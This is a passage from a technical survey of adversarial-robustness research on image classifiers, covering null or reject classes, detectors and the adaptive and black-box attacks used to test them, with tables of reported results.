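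On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images lowered the network's median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class, because the same kind of program had drawn them. It had apparently learned the program's style rather than what makes an input invalid.

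### NULL labelling

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, designed a null class to stop transferred attacks. Their black-box attacker has a small set of labelled images and can ask the target for labels, but can't see its weights or scores. In the "blind" model, which is harder for the attacker, the attacker can't query the target at all.

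Hosseini and colleagues regard an adversarial example made on a substitute model as a noisy copy of one that would fool the target. Ordinary classifiers usually give nearby points the same label, so the noisy copy usually fools the target too. They therefore train the target so that its output moves smoothly from the true label towards NULL as the perturbation grows. They didn't label every perturbed image NULL outright, because the network would then also reject ordinary images that differ slightly from its training set.

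The training has three steps:

1. Train the network on unaltered images for one epoch, so that its gradients give realistic adversarial examples.
2. Attack a set of validation images by changing one pixel at a time until the label changes. Let $f(\varepsilon)$ be the fraction of images that needed changes to less than a share $\varepsilon$ of their pixels.
3. Train for another 200 epochs. Use each image unaltered with probability $\alpha = 0.5$. Otherwise alter some of its pixels and use $f$ to set how much of the label goes to NULL.

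For example, if half of the validation images change label before the attack has altered 5% of their pixels, then $f(0.05) = 0.5$. A digit with 39 of its 784 pixels altered therefore gets a null probability of about 0.5.

The third step alternates between an attack and a weight update:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_0 = n} L(\theta, x + \delta, z_T)$$

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, L(\theta, x, z) + (1 - \alpha)\, L(\theta, x + \delta^*, z_A)$$

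Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of altered pixels, and $n$ is drawn at random between 1 and the smallest number for which $f$ reaches 1. The attack's target $z_T$ assigns a probability of $1/K$ to each real class and 0 to NULL, so the attack doesn't favour any particular wrong class. It computes one gradient, picks the $n$ pixels that seem to lower the loss most when changed, and sets each to 0 or 1.

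The vectors $z$ and $z_A$ are the labels for the unaltered and altered image. Both use label smoothing, which gives the true class a probability $q$ slightly below 1 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If $p$ is the null probability from $f$, the entries of $z_A$ are

$$\text{true class: } q(1-p), \qquad \text{each other class: } \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1}, \qquad \text{NULL: } p.$$

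With ten classes and $q = 0.9$, the setting for MNIST, this gives the following labels.

| Null probability $p$ | True class | Each other class | NULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.0111 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0056 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The targets in the middle row sum to 1 (0.45 + 9 × 0.0056 + 0.5). A network that reproduced them exactly would predict NULL by a small margin. The highest target switches from the true class to NULL when $q(1-p) = p$, or at $p = q/(1+q) \approx 0.47$, and it is never a wrong class.

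Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They reduced the traffic-sign images to 28 × 28 greyscale. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training | MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 97.77% |
| NULL labelling | 99.46% | 97.37% |
| Adversarial training, few pixels altered | 98.81% | 97.05% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 99.39% | 96.80% |

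NULL labelling barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy figures presumably count a wrongly rejected image as an error. If so, the false positive rate is at most 0.54% on MNIST and 2.63% on traffic signs.

The attacker trained a substitute on 100 digits or 150 traffic signs and perturbed inputs by 2.5% to 20% of the largest possible size. An attack counted as successful only if the target's answer was neither the true label nor NULL. On MNIST, no transferred example succeeded against NULL labelling. Against an ordinary MNIST network, even attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label succeeded 66% of the time at a perturbation of 10%, without any queries. On traffic signs, attacks that altered a few pixels had a success rate close to zero against NULL labelling, and ℓ∞ attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

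Queries helped the attacker very little because the target returned NULL for most of the altered images, and a NULL output gives no information about where the boundaries between the real classes lie.

The failures on traffic signs came mainly from moderate perturbations. The network usually gave slightly altered signs their true label and heavily altered ones NULL, but it sometimes labelled moderately altered signs as the wrong sign. The training labels may explain this. For traffic signs $q$ is 0.6, so at the switching point the true class and NULL each have a target of only 0.375. A wrong class therefore needs a much smaller probability to be the top prediction there than it does for slight or heavy perturbations.

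The results are good evidence that the method works against simple transferred attacks. The network trained only on images with a few altered pixels, but it also resisted most ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient masking can't explain this resistance, because the attacker used another model's gradients. But the attackers were weak, because their substitute models were trained starting from very few images and the untargeted attacks used a single gradient. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test a white-box attack, which the method was not meant to stop.

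They also tried an older rubbish-class method, which trains the network to assign every class equal probability when an input is invalid, and then applies a threshold. This made the network more robust, but it balanced accuracy and detection less well than NULL labelling.

### Full labels for every adversarial example

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, give each adversarial example the full label "outlier", however small its perturbation. They began with a statistical test of whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. A set of 50 to 100 adversarial examples was usually enough to distinguish them from ordinary inputs. The test doesn't work on a single input, so they trained a classifier to do that.

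They first train an ordinary network and compute adversarial examples for its training images. They then train a new network with an extra class, on batches that are two thirds unaltered images and one third adversarial examples. Unlike Hosseini and colleagues, they don't recompute the examples as the new network changes.

On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of them. Graded labels caused no such drop in accuracy in Hosseini and colleagues' tests. This fits their argument for grading, although the two sets of tests used different networks and attacks.

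The next table shows the results for adversarial examples computed on the new network itself. The saliency-map attack, which defensive distillation at first seemed to stop, changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. Examples in neither column got their correct label.

| Attack in training | Attack in test | Rejected | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 0.275 | Fast gradient sign, 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.02% |
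| Saliency map | Saliency map | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient sign, 0.1 | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient sign, 0.4 | 98.45% | 1.33% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.275 | Saliency map | 9.63% | 90.37% |

In the last row, the network fails on 90% of examples from an attack it wasn't trained on, although the same kind of network looks almost perfectly defended in the first row. Like the ImageNet network with its fooling images, it seems to have learned to recognise examples made by one method. Training on the saliency-map attack generalised better to other attacks. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks, which need more computation, get past the defence.

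Results on other data were mixed. In an Android malware detector, the extra class made almost no difference to the fast gradient sign method, which still caused errors on about 92% of inputs. The saliency-map attack also still succeeded, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features per program instead of 2.3. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the networks were small and had few classes, and that the defender needs examples of an attack before training against it.

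### Null samples that need no attack

Roos avoids that last requirement by making null samples without an attack. In the three-pixel example, random noise was enough to fill the space between the ramps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, or about $10^{1888}$ possible images, so random samples will almost never land near a digit. Roos therefore used three kinds of null sample:

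- uniform noise;
- the average of two images of different digits;
- a digit cut into square tiles and shuffled, with tiles from 1 × 1 to 14 × 14 pixels.

Roos trained 30 networks for each combination of the three kinds of null samples, which made up half of the training images, and another 30 without null samples. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.23% without null samples and slightly lower with them.

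Roos tested the null-trained networks on fast-gradient examples computed on each ordinary network, using the smallest step that fooled it. Training on uniform noise alone helped only slightly. Networks trained on averaged digits resisted perturbations up to about 0.6, and those trained on shuffled digits resisted them from about 0.5 upwards. Networks trained on both made almost no wrong classifications at any perturbation size, but they rejected nearly every image with a perturbation above 0.1, including many that people can read easily.

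Roos's explanation for the success of averaged digits depends, like the success of 1-bit rounding, on MNIST digits being almost entirely black and white. Averaging two digits makes a pixel grey wherever they differ, and a fast-gradient perturbation also turns black and white pixels grey. The network may therefore have learned little more than to reject images with too much grey in the wrong places. That rule would be useless for photographs, which are full of intermediate pixel values.

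The attack was also weak, because it took one step and used a model without a null class. Roos says the approach still needs tests on photographs and with PGD.

### Specialists that have to agree

An ensemble can reject inputs without any null samples. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, introduced the ensemble of 21 networks that He and colleagues later bypassed. It uses a confidence threshold, rather than a trained null output, to assign an input to a reject class when the networks disagree.

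To choose each specialist's classes, Abbasi and Gagné computed fast-gradient examples for 5,000 training images and counted which wrong labels each class received. For each class, they trained one specialist on the classes it was most often mistaken for and another on all the rest. They did not train the specialists on the adversarial examples. Of the 21 networks, 11 were trained on each class.

If all 11 networks trained on a class vote for it, the ensemble averages their probabilities, and the confidence is usually high. Otherwise, it averages the probabilities from all 21 networks. No class can then have more than 10 votes, so if the networks that didn't vote for a class give it almost no probability, the ensemble's confidence in that class is at most about 10/21, or 0.48. The ensemble then rejects the input because the confidence is below a fixed threshold of 0.5.

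A fuller version, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020), compares the specialists with one ordinary network and with five ordinary networks, each with its own best threshold. The attacked rows show the share of transferred examples that were mislabelled and not rejected. The unaltered rows count accepted mistakes and rejected correct answers.

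| Test | One network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 48.21% | 24.02% | 18.58% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 41.5% | 28.5% | 24% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 88.68% | 72.73% | 54.24% |
| MNIST, unaltered | 0.84% | 1.1% | 0.73% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 59.37% | 36.59% | 25.66% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 12.11% | 18.5% | 21.25% |

Much of the gain comes simply from using several networks, since five ordinary ones give more than half of the improvement in most of the table rows for attacked images. The specialists add some further improvement, but they raise the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by nine percentage points, and more than half of the DeepFool examples on MNIST still get past the defence.

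Abbasi and colleagues also computed attacks directly on the ensemble. A ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 13.63% of MNIST images, compared with 66.84% for one network. This attack used the ensemble's ordinary loss and was not designed to win all 11 votes for a wrong class, so the result is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an attack designed to do so.

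### When is it useful to reject an input?

Rejection helps when someone can deal with the rejected input without much difficulty. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a rejected sample leads to another test, which is far better than a wrong diagnosis. They also suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver, but this example is weaker because the driver may have only a second or two to react, and some cars have no driver. A malware filter can block whatever it rejects, provided that it rarely rejects legitimate files.

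A null class doesn't help if a rejection is enough for the attacker. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may succeed whether the classifier outputs NULL or the wrong sign, and someone who wants to halt a mail-sorting machine only needs to make it reject the addresses. Roos's best networks would make such attacks easy, since they reject digits with perturbations far too small to affect a person's reading.

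The usual measure of success counts every rejected adversarial example as a win for the defender, so a model that rejected all inputs would get a perfect score. Detection rates therefore need to be reported with false positive rates. If attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most rejected inputs are clean. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its null class catches 99 of those with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Its staff would have to check about 5,100 rejected images a day, and only about one in fifty would be an attack.

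## Can an attacker who knows of the null class avoid it?

A null class gives a digit classifier an eleventh output. The network is otherwise an ordinary classifier with usable gradients, so the usual attacks still work if the attacker chooses the goal carefully. An attack that only lowers the true digit's score may end in the null class, which counts as a failure for the attacker. An attack aimed at a particular wrong digit succeeds only if that digit's logit is the highest of all eleven, including the null class's.

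The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack can avoid the null class without any change. Its loss is the largest logit among the other classes, including the null class, minus the target's logit. In the earlier example, an altered image had logits of 8 for "seven", 2 for "one" and 10 for NULL. For an attacker who wants "seven", the loss is 10 − 8 = 2, so the next step lowers the NULL logit relative to the logit for "seven". Once the loss drops below zero, the network accepts the image and labels it a seven.

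### Attacking an outlier class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran this attack on Grosse and colleagues' defence, which assigns all adversarial examples to an extra "outlier" class. Carlini and Wagner trained that class on examples from their own attack and tested it on MNIST against three attackers.

| What the attacker has | Result | Average ℓ2 without the defence | Average ℓ2 with it |
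|---|---|---|---|
| An undefended network only | 98.5% rejected | – | – |
| The defended network's weights | 100% success | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A defended copy trained on other data | 98% success | 5.1 | 5.3 |

An attacker with the weights always succeeded, using perturbations only 10% longer than those for an undefended network. The defence did much better in the first row, where the network assigned all but 1.5% of the examples to the null class and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded.

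The attacker in the last row knew how the defender had trained the network but didn't have its weights. Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half, trained one defended network on each half, and used adversarial examples made on one to attack the other. Transfer needed much larger perturbations, but this was equally true without the defence.

MNIST was also easier to defend than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, which Grosse and colleagues had not claimed to defend, the extra class had to reject 40% of unaltered images to detect 70% of the attacks that were not designed to evade it.

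A separate detector needs one more step, because the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with $N + 1$ outputs. If $Z_F$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects the image, then

$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

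Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra output is (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, and the merged function $G$ labels the input adversarial. If the detector's output is −0.25, the extra output is (1 − 0.25) × 8 = 6, and $G$ returns the classifier's label. This works as long as the largest logit is positive. The attacker can then run the ordinary targeted attack on $G$. The formula also keeps the extra output on a similar scale to the logits, which matters because the attack uses a single constant to balance the length of the perturbation against the loss.

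This attack always succeeded against a detector by Gong and colleagues, which had caught 98% of adversarial examples made without taking it into account. The average perturbation on MNIST was 2.31. The attack also completely defeated a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's internal values. The average perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small to see.

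Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they tested. They warn that a detector often looks much more robust than it is when attacked with the most obvious loss function, so a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has tried several losses.

### Would NULL labelling do better?

Hosseini and colleagues reported that no transferred example fooled their MNIST network with graded NULL labels, whereas 98% fooled the network with an outlier class. The size of the perturbations doesn't explain the gap, because their attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.2, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, slightly more than the average of 5.3 in the table.

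The attacker's limited knowledge partly explains the results. In the blind setting, which allows no queries, the attacker used a substitute model without a null class. The outlier class did almost as well against adversarial examples from an undefended network, so good results in this setting don't depend on graded labels.

In the black-box setting, the attacker gave the substitute a null class but still failed on MNIST. That attacker started from 100 digits and used much simpler attacks, while the attacker with the defended copy had half of the training set. The amount of data and the strength of the attack are the most likely reasons for the different results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate them.

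Perhaps no one has published a direct adaptive test of NULL labelling. Hosseini and colleagues didn't run one, and the method is not among the ten detectors above or the fourteen surveyed later in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021).

The best available evidence on graded labels comes from a related method. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, also train a network to become less sure as the perturbation grows, but without a null class. The target for an altered image shifts from the true label towards equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

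$$\text{true class: } \lambda + \frac{1 - \lambda}{K}, \qquad \text{each other class: } \frac{1 - \lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for an image altered by a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 for one altered by half of it. The network rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold, which is set so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. Half of each training batch consists of adversarial examples from a 40-step attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class, since only confident mistakes get past the threshold.

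Stutz and colleagues tested the network with several white-box and black-box attacks that also maximised confidence, and counted the worst result for each image. The table gives the share of images with an accepted wrong answer. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Both methods used the same rejection rule and trained only on the ℓ∞ budgets in the first row for each data set.

| Data set and budget | Adversarial training | Calibrated training |
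|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The calibrated network's main advantage is against perturbations it wasn't trained on. Adversarial training requires confident answers throughout the budget, and an adversarially trained network often stays confident beyond it, where its answers are wrong. The calibrated network's confidence is already low at the edge of the budget and tends to stay low beyond it.

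The SVHN results suggest that the attacks missed some adversarial examples. On the calibrated network, the best single attack found errors on 23.6% of images, while all the attacks combined found errors on 39.1%. With adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. When attacks find different errors, as they did on the calibrated network, a better attack will usually find more.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues retrained the method and attacked it harder in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). The error rate was 16.8% on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and 54.7% on SVHN and 72.3% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also counted rejected unaltered images as errors, but that can explain only part of the increase. Graded targets therefore seem to give real robustness on MNIST but little on CIFAR-10 under the usual budget. NULL labelling would probably do worse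 in a white-box test, because it trains on a much weaker attack.

### Is it easier to detect an attack than to classify it?

Tramèr proves that, if the computation needed is ignored, detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Researchers had often turned to detection because it seemed the easier task.

The proof counts a detector as robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects:

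1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker moves each pixel of an image $x$ by up to 4/255. The search always finds an accepted point, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within 4/255 of the attacked image. Any point it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from $x$. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be right.

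Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for a deep network, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that its existence is still surprising if the detector is much better than known classifiers. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. For example, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but do far worse on new ones. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that a slow search at test time could help.

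Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If an attacker moves an image by $\varepsilon$ to a point that the classifier labels wrongly, the halfway point still has the right label and is close enough to trigger the rejection. But this detector also rejects unaltered images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

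Anyone can use the result to check a detection claim, by comparing the robust accuracy the claim implies at half the perturbation budget with that of the best known classifier. Tramèr did this for fourteen published detectors, and twelve implied a classifier much more robust than any known at the time. Grosse and colleagues' claim implies at least 98% robust accuracy on MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.25, where the best classifier had 94%. Feature squeezing's claim on ImageNet implies 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implies 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%.

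Raghuram and colleagues reported at least 74% for their detector on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. This claim could not be true, because the budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker could usually replace the image with a genuine digit of another class, which no detector should reject.

Most of the fourteen detectors had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector. The check can't confirm a modest claim, because a detector can be weaker than reported even when its reported results don't imply a record. The check also covers only worst-case perturbations, so it doesn't limit how well a null class can work against an attacker who can't see the model.

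### Rejection with a proof

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a null class with a mathematical guarantee. Their method calculates, layer by layer, the range that each internal value can take under all allowed perturbations. They train the network to score either the true class or the null class above every wrong class throughout those ranges. As with randomised smoothing, the certified figure doesn't depend on any attack.

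Tramèr compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier that can't reject.

| ℓ∞ budget | Certified, with a null class | Certified, no rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | – | 39% |
| 8/255 | 37% | 33% |
| 16/255 | 32% | – |

With the null class, accuracy is similar at roughly twice the perturbation budget, as the theorem would predict. At the same budget of 8/255, accuracy is only four points higher, and some of that gain could come from other differences between the two methods.

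*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to several null classes. Adding these classes without other changes can produce a degenerate model that doesn't make full use of them, so the training includes an extra term to prevent this. The paper reports a better balance between ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

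*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in a two-class problem, rejection can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses the rejection region.

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, offer a different guarantee. Their classifier rejects an input if its internal representation is too far from those of training images in the predicted class. With a chosen probability, any adversarial example made from a training image must then either be rejected or have a perturbation of at least

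$$\frac{b - a}{M},$$

where $a$ is the largest distance at which the classifier still accepts an input, $b$ is the distance that separates the two classes with that probability, and $M$ limits how fast the representation can change as the image changes. If $b$ is 0.9, $a$ is 0.5 and $M$ is 20, the guarantee covers perturbations shorter than 0.02. A larger $M$ shrinks it, and if $a$ exceeds $b$ there is no guarantee at all. The tests used the fast gradient sign method, which is too weak to show how the detector would do against an informed attacker.

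### Training a verifier against adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) provide a stronger test in *Learning to Verify*. They leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on examples that fool both the classifier and the current verifier. The system rejects a test image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a probability below a threshold. The thresholds used reject about 5% of unaltered images.

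They attacked each detector through its own score and measured the bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepted. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, four standard detectors had bypass rates of 97% to 100%. The verifier's rates were 57% on CIFAR-10, 57% on SVHN and 51% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Two attacks that the verifier hadn't trained on gave nearly the same results.

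Almost all of the verifier's resistance to bypass came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. The paper's other idea, which uses patterns of internal values to make the training examples harder to spot, improved accuracy on unaltered images but made the verifier easier to bypass.

More than half of the attacks still succeeded, even though each targeted one wrong class chosen in advance. An attacker who could choose the easiest of the nine wrong classes would succeed more often. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.0 also bypassed the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although that limit is six times the usual one.

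### What if the attacker wants a rejection?

These studies score rejected images differently, as the table shows.

| Score | Unaltered image rejected | Altered image rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust accuracy | Error | Error |
| Tramèr | Error | No error |
| Stutz and colleagues | Left out, unless an altered version is accepted | No error |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Reported separately | Attack caught |
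| Chen and colleagues | Full cost | Cost falls as the perturbation grows |

An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working needs to force rejections. Chen and colleagues do this to a model with a null class by maximising the probability of that class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \alpha\varepsilon} \; \log F(x + \delta)_{\text{NULL}}$$

$\alpha$ is the fraction of the budget within which a rejection counts as a failure. At $\alpha = 0$, only rejecting an unaltered image counts, while at $\alpha = 1$ every rejection does, which gives ordinary robust accuracy. A designer can also use a penalty that decreases as the perturbation grows, such as $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^2$ for a perturbation of size $r$. Rejecting an image altered by a quarter of the budget then counts as 0.56 of an error, and rejecting one altered by the full budget counts as zero.

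An attacker can easily force the calibrated network to reject inputs. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues made it reject 99.3% of digits by changing each pixel by no more than 0.02. The network is trained to lower its confidence steeply as the perturbation grows, which stops confident mistakes but also lets a tiny perturbation trigger a rejection. At a tenth of the perturbation budget, the target for the true class is already only 0.41, and on SVHN the network rejects any input with confidence below about 0.6.

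Chen and colleagues designed their own method to accept small perturbations and reject large ones. It starts from an adversarially trained classifier and rejects inputs in a narrow band around its class boundaries. Suppose the attacker's budget is 8/255, every image is at least 6/255 from a boundary, and the band extends 2/255 on each side. An attacker who uses the whole budget to cross a boundary gets at most 2/255 past it, still inside the band, so the system rejects the image. A move of less than 4/255 never reaches the band, and the system gives the right label. A wider band would stop larger attacks but would also cause the system to reject smaller ones.

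The system checks whether an input is in the band by running a short PGD attack on it, and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 this takes ten steps of PGD for every prediction, with changes of up to 0.0055 per pixel value. Chen and colleagues attacked the system with BPDA, using the identity in place of the PGD loop, which is a reasonable substitute because the loop changes the image so little. They also ran adaptive attacks on the other methods, including a version of Sheikholeslami and colleagues' null class that they trained with PGD and without the certificate. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10.

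| Method | 8/255, rejecting altered images is free | 8/255, rejections within 0.4/255 count | 16/255, rejecting altered images is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| Null class trained with PGD | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| Calibrated training | 72.3% | 100% | 91.2% |
| PGD check on a TRADES network | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

The explicit null class did slightly worse than a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. Its error rate was the same for every rejection cost tested, which suggests that the network rarely used the class. On MNIST, its error rate was 13.5% at the perturbation budget used in training, 0.3, but 100% at 0.4, so the network didn't learn to reject perturbations larger than those in training.

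The PGD check gave the best results, and its 57.1% accuracy is plausible by Tramèr's test, since the best classifier at 4/255 had 79%. But the benefit depends on rejections doing little harm. If every rejection within 8/255 counts as an error, accuracy falls to 45.9% or less. On MNIST, the same kind of system kept 95.8% accuracy at 0.3 when rejections of altered digits didn't count as errors, but only 0.4% when they did, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it from classifying digits could do so with almost any digit.

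## What are the defences worth when the attacker cannot see the model?

Many of the attacks described so far need the model's weights, which many attackers don't have. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret, return only the top label, charge for each query and block accounts that send too many. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) argues that white-box assumptions are often unrealistic for such services. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) adds that a long series of similar images may make an administrator suspicious. A defence that fails against white-box attacks might therefore still protect a real service, and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs less than adversarial training does.

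Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and try to keep only a short key secret. A model's weights make a poor key because replacing them means retraining the model, and every answer reveals something about them. If a company built its model on public weights, anyone can download a closely related model. A model that runs on a phone gives the user a copy of the weights.

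Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep the model's weights secret, but they would at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. They reject arguments that rely on the attacker's computing time, but a limit on queries is more reasonable if the service enforces it, because every query passes through the defender's server. A defence should therefore be judged against an attacker who knows its design but has to learn about the weights from a limited number of answers.

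### Nine defences against substitute models

*Beware the Black-Box*, by Kaleel Mahmood and three colleagues, tests nine defences in a similar setting. They include BaRT, k-Winners-Take-All, error-correcting codes, ensemble diversity and The Odds are Odd, the detector that checks how noise changes an image's logits. All the attacks use a substitute model. In the "pure" version, the substitute learns from the original training images and labels. In the adaptive version, the attacker first uses the defence to label the images, so the substitute also learns the defence's mistakes. The adaptive attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training images.

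The team measured each defence's gain, which is its accuracy on the adversarial examples minus that of an undefended network under the same attack. Against an adaptive attacker with all the training images, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A different set of seven gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

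Buffer Zones did best. It runs several networks, each with its own secret transformation of the input, and rejects any image on which they disagree. Under the attack that worked best on undefended networks, it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. BaRT gained more than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST. With ten transformations on CIFAR-10, it usually did worse than no defence, because it got only about 48% of unaltered images right.

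Defences can do better or worse in these tests than in white-box ones. k-Winners-Take-All, which masks its gradients, looked strong under ordinary PGD, but against attacks using a substitute model's gradients it did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. The Odds detector caught nothing when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with full access, but here it gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the same attack used on Buffer Zones. The team attributes this gain to the fact that a rejected image gives the attacker no label for training the substitute.

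That advantage depends partly on the test, because the team chose not to give the substitute a class for rejected images. Carlini and Wagner's attacker, who trained a copy of the defence with its outlier class, did much better. The Odds detector's average gain also shrank to only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The team left out query-only attacks, partly because earlier work had found that a little random noise can stop them.

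### How noise spoils an estimated gradient

An attacker who estimates a gradient from scores subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the defender adds fresh random noise to each query, the noise can change the result more than the attacker's own step does. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write the resulting estimate as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - J(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u,$$

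where $J$ is the margin, $\mu$ is the size of the attacker's step and $\nu$ is the size of the defender's noise. The vectors $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent draws of Gaussian noise.

If the margin is roughly linear near $x$, the attacker's step typically changes it by $\mu$ times the slope, and the two draws of noise change the difference by $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$ times the slope. The slope cancels, so the ratio of noise to signal is $\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu$. With $\nu = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the noise is 14 times as large as the signal, and an attacker who keeps every step that seems to lower the margin makes the wrong choice 48% of the time. With $\mu = 0.01$, the error rate is 30%.

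Qin and colleagues prove that their bound on the number of queries an attacker needs grows with $\nu/\mu$. But Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is an upper bound, and a guarantee for the defender would require a lower bound.

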